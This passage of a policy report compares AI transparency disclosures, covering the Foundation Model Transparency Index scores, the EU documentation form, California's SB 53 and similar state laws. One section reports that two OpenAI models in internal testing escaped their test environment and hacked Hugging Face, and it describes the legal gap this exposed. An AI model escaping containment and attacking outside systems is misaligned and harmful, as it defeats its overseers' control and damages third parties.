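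The list of companies had changed too. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years went from an average of 55 to 49, a fall of only 6 points. But IBM and Writer raised that average. The other seven all declined, and the median of the nine fell from 55 to 41. Most of these companies seem to have done worse against the new questions, but the 17-point fall greatly overstates how much the same companies changed.

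Individual answers give firmer evidence that some companies now disclose less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024, but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and emissions involved in training. Meta disclosed the type and number of its processors in 2024, but only the type in 2025. It also published no technical report for its new model, Llama 4. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and a change of author cannot explain the fall, because Meta prepared its own report in both years.

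Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. It wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the Index switched from assessing Mistral 7B, which anyone can download, to Medium 3, which Mistral keeps closed. Mistral lost all of its upstream points.

The changes also affect the proposal, which relied on a fixed list of questions. Revising the list made sense, since the old one had no questions on synthetic training data or AI agents. But only nine questions are identical in a company's 2024 and 2025 reports.

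### Answers that companies withheld

By 2025 several companies were marking the questions they left unanswered, as the proposal had asked. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google said the same of 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, arguing for instance that figures on computing power, combined with a model's size and design, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models.

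Anthropic used the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Readers can see where information is missing, but the sentence does not help them judge whether secrecy is justified in any particular case.

IBM, in contrast, earned every upstream point. It estimated the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final training run and later refinement. Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. Both companies also disclosed the computing power they used in training, and no other company disclosed either figure. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most computing power. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can answer nearly all the questions, but Google or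 OpenAI might have more to lose by answering them.

### Why company-written reports scored higher

The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six. Preparing a report can raise a company's score because the company can reveal facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organizes its staff. On 59 percent of the upstream indicators, only companies that prepared their own reports scored any points.

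But the companies chose whether to take part, and those already inclined to be open may have been more willing. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something a company must already have made public, such as a change log or the model itself. Writing a report should not affect these scores, but the companies that wrote one averaged 4.6 points out of six, compared with 3.5 for the others.

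The gap also depends heavily on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The other four companies that wrote their own reports averaged 36.5, and Anthropic, which did not write one, scored higher than each of them. Anthropic did discuss its scores at length with the researchers, which makes the two groups even less distinct. Such discussions generally mattered, as scores across all 13 companies rose by an average of 9.7 points after the researchers sent out their first results.

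The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, still relies on the finding that transparency fell in 2025.

### The White House promises and companies' own reports

Wan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues of whether 16 companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. There was the least evidence that companies had kept their promise to protect model weights from theft, and 11 of the 16 had published nothing on it by the end of 2024.

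In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such security measures. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues report that some of the disclosures were new and were made in response to the Index. This is fairly direct evidence that asking companies a fixed question can get them to disclose information that a general promise had not.

Companies have also been unreliable about publishing the reports they promised. According to Stanford HAI, Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments.

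Some companies publish reports on subjects and schedules of their own choosing. Anthropic has analyzed a million consumer conversations with Claude and published findings on the work people use it for. Wan and colleagues consider Anthropic a leader on usage data, although no company in the 2025 Index gave detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

Anthropic also publishes Threat Intelligence Reports on people who misuse its models, to help governments, security teams and other AI developers stop similar threats. According to *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026), the September 2026 edition covers cases including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and the development of guidance software for weapons in Yemen.

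Such case studies provide context that a table of 100 answers would lack, but they do not follow a list of questions set by outsiders. They also describe only operations that Anthropic detected and stopped, so they do not give the rates of harmful output that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. A reader could not tell which company's model people misuse more by comparing Anthropic's cases with another company's.

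Allison-Hope and Wallace want disclosures to become more consistent and comparable, but they would begin by asking who needs the information and for what decisions. The 2024 proposal instead addressed the needs of researchers, customers, regulators and the public in a single document. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope advises it. The nonprofit has published its own recommendations on disclosure.

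In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) quote him in *AI leaders say they want transparency* and argue that governments should require AI companies to publish a single figure, the amount of computing power they use, which the companies already track. In the 2025 Index, OpenAI earned none of the nine points for computing power.

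## Disclosure rules in Europe and the United States, 2025 to 2026

Of the six policies that Bommasani and colleagues compared in 2024, only the EU AI Act now binds developers. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the Foundation Model Transparency Act lapsed the same month when the 118th Congress ended. The White House commitments and Canada's code were always voluntary. Canada had meant its code to serve until an AI law took effect, but the bill died in Parliament, also in January 2025. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7 code, in which companies publicly answer a common questionnaire about how they follow it.

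### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. It includes the *Model Documentation Form* for recording facts about a model, though signatories can record the same facts in another format.

The form has three kinds of readers: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products.

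| Subject | For all three | For regulators only | For downstream companies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name, release dates, earlier models it is based on | Proof of authenticity | – |
| Properties | Architecture, types of input and output | Design specifications and the reasons for them | – |
| Distribution | – | Channels and level of access, link to the license | Channels and type of license available to them |
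| Use | Usage policy, intended uses, suitable types of AI system | – | Means of integration, required hardware and software |
| Training | – | Main stages, key design choices and the reasons for them | – |
| Data | Types, provenance, curation | How the company obtained and selected the data, amount, scope, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | – |
| Computing power and energy | – | Training time, computing power for training and for running the model, training energy, methods of measurement | – |

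The precision of some answers depends on who receives them. The AI Office can learn the model's number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream companies see only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. National authorities see the computing power used for training only to the nearest order of magnitude. Only the AI Office and downstream companies see the maximum sizes of inputs and outputs.

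The form sets stricter rules for calculating figures than the 2024 proposal does. Companies must give training energy in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and describe how they measured or estimated it. If they cannot estimate it, they must state what information they lack. A company that followed these instructions would be unlikely to repeat the error in the example entry for Llama 2. But the form has no fields for data workers' wages, the number of people who use the model, or the rate of harmful output.

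It is also not a public report. The code's transparency chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, requires signatories to publish only contact details that the AI Office and downstream companies can use to request information. Signatories are "encouraged to consider" publishing the rest. Downstream companies should receive their part without having to ask, but regulators see theirs only if the AI Office requests it. Each request must give a legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary, and the recipients must keep trade secrets confidential. A company could therefore fill in the fields on energy and computing power without anyone outside the company reading them.

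The AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models that meet the act's conditions do not have to follow the transparency chapter, unless their models pose what the act calls systemic risk. This exemption spares many small research groups the paperwork that EleutherAI worried about.

### The California report

California's disclosure law grew out of the veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should regulate such models.

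*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know about their models and outsiders can check it. Several contributors had worked on the proposal or the Index. Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, and Percy Liang, a senior adviser, had both co-written the proposal. Alexander Wan, the first author of the 2025 Index, helped write the report, and Narayanan reviewed a draft.

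The report cites the 2024 proposal twice, without recommending its format either time. One citation supports the statement that the White House and G7 had called for public transparency reports, and the other the point that policymakers must decide what companies should disclose and to whom.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues rely much more on the 2024 Index. They use its scores to help identify where the public lacks information, and single out data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and the effects of models. To track those effects, they suggest that companies that host models could publish periodic reports on how widely people use each model. This would cover open models, whose developers often cannot count their users.

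### From the report to SB 53

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to include a transparency report. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the working group's recommendations for the new provisions. The version that became law in September was considerably weaker, as two state Assembly analyses show: Bennett's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (July 2025) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (September 2025).

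| Provision | Bill in summer 2025 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the full rules apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments in the report | Full results and the steps taken in response | Summaries |
| Outside evaluators | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they could reveal | The extent of their involvement |
| Decision to release a risky model | Reasons and process | Not required |
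| Risks from models used inside the company | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Trade groups had asked the legislature to drop the separate transparency report and let companies rely on their model cards, with a high-level summary of the evaluations and any outside involvement. The final law includes most of what they asked for.

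### What SB 53 requires

The law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", who train foundation models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a transparency report containing

1. its website,
2. a way for people to contact it,
3. the model's release date,
4. the languages the model supports,
5. the types of output it produces,
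6. its intended uses,
7. general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. Its transparency reports must summarize

1. its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model under that framework,
2. the results of those assessments,
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part,
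4. other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A company that releases no such model in a year does not have to report that year, however many people use its existing models. Deploying means making the model available to others, except mainly for development or testing, so developers do not have to publish a report on a model they use only internally. Large developers must still send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

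A company can put the required information in a system card or model card instead of a separate document. It can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The duty to explain redactions resembles the proposal's rule that companies should mark and explain their blank fields, but it is legally binding. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

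### How much of the proposal SB 53 covers

Bommasani and colleagues have not scored SB 53, but their three conditions for a match are easy to apply to its eleven items. The count below is new and, like theirs, leans toward recording no match.

| Required item | Matching indicators |
|---|---|
| Website | None |
| Way to contact the developer | Feedback channel |
| Release date | None |
| Languages | None |
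| Types of output | Types of output |
| Intended uses; restrictions and conditions | Permitted uses |
| Risk assessments; their results | Description of risks, evaluation of intentional harm, evaluation of unintentional harm |
| Involvement of outside evaluators | Third-party evaluation of risks |
| Other steps under the framework | None |

That makes seven matches out of 100, four of which apply only to large developers. A more generous annotator might add the description of mitigations, because the framework has to cover them. The White House commitments also had seven matches in 2024, and the EU AI Act had 30. Those totals covered whole policies, however, and SB 53 would score somewhat higher if its count included the framework.

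None of the seven matches is upstream, because SB 53 does not require companies to disclose anything about their data, labor, energy or computing power. Another California law, AB 2013, does require developers to publish information about training data.

The four matches on risk are also narrower than the indicators. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company could therefore comply without mentioning bias or bad medical advice.

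The law also does not standardize companies' answers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required companies to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks. Two companies could therefore both comply while publishing summaries that readers cannot compare.

### Disputes over compliance

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the accusation for Fortune in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The White House commitments had no penalties, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Breaking such a promise can therefore be illegal in California,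 which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

The accusation came from a private group, which is roughly how critics had expected enforcement to work. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The audits that legislators removed from the bill would have provided a regular check.

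In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which exposed another gap in SB 53. The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, and the company did so voluntarily, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on the models because it had not deployed them. The law has a separate system for reporting "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 version of the bill also counted financial or property damage, so it might have covered the hack. Wiener now considers the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

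In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. The changes would close much of the gap that the hack exposed, but they would not require transparency reports to cover usage, labor or energy.

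### New York, Illinois and the advice from Carnegie

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's and finds that all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53. The version it passed required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses. But it did not require a transparency report for each deployed model, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a key difference from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

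Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, advise governments on how to implement such laws. California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They urge the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider SB 53 a "critical first step", but many of them are hardly neutral. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another author of both reports, has since joined Anthropic, which the law regulates.

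### The free-speech objection

Compulsory reports may violate the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech. Part of California's AB 587 required large social media platforms to report to the state how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. X sued on this ground, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional. The court reasoned that they forced companies to express opinions on politically contested categories, so California had to satisfy the strictest constitutional test and probably could not. In February 2025 the state agreed not to enforce the requirements.

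Supporters of disclosure can reply that courts are more lenient when a law requires businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. The seven basic items in SB 53, such as the release date and supported languages, fit this description. Risk summaries are more vulnerable to legal challenge because deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes judgment. But SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and describe its own assessments, so the state is not imposing its view of what is dangerous.

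The objection threatens the usage reports that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed more seriously, because a company would have to define categories of harmful output, much as AB 587 required of social media platforms. A requirement to report figures on defamation or wrong medical advice might survive a challenge, but one covering hate speech or political misinformation would closely resemble what the court rejected. A law requiring companies to report energy use and computing power would be much safer, since they can do so without taking a political position.

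### Evidence of influence

| Rule or report | Best evidence that the proposal influenced it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| California report | Two citations and shared authors | It did not adopt the format |
| EU form | One shared author and similar content | Its fields implement the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Similar content and an indirect link through the California report | It also drew on companies' earlier promises |
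| New York and Illinois laws | Similar content only | Any influence probably came through SB 53 |

Bommasani was a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the EU code's transparency chapter, so he could have applied the proposal's ideas there. However, the form implements two annexes of the AI Act, and negotiators had agreed on the act two months before the proposal appeared. He is more likely to have influenced details such as units and methods of measurement than the choice of subjects, but the chapter does not credit individual drafters or cite the proposal.

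SB 53's link to the California report is well documented. The law names the report in its findings, and Wiener told a legislative hearing that the bill had incorporated "aspects" of it, according to a CalMatters transcript. The committee's July and September analyses cite the California report, not the 2024 proposal, when discussing the transparency report. The proposal may therefore have influenced the law through Bommasani and Liang, but there is no direct evidence that legislators used it.

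SB 53's requirements also have other plausible sources. Senator Scott Wiener said that the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made, and the White House and G7 had asked for transparency reports in 2023. Anthropic told the legislature that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The law's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", which sounds much like the proposal, but the law prescribes no standard form.
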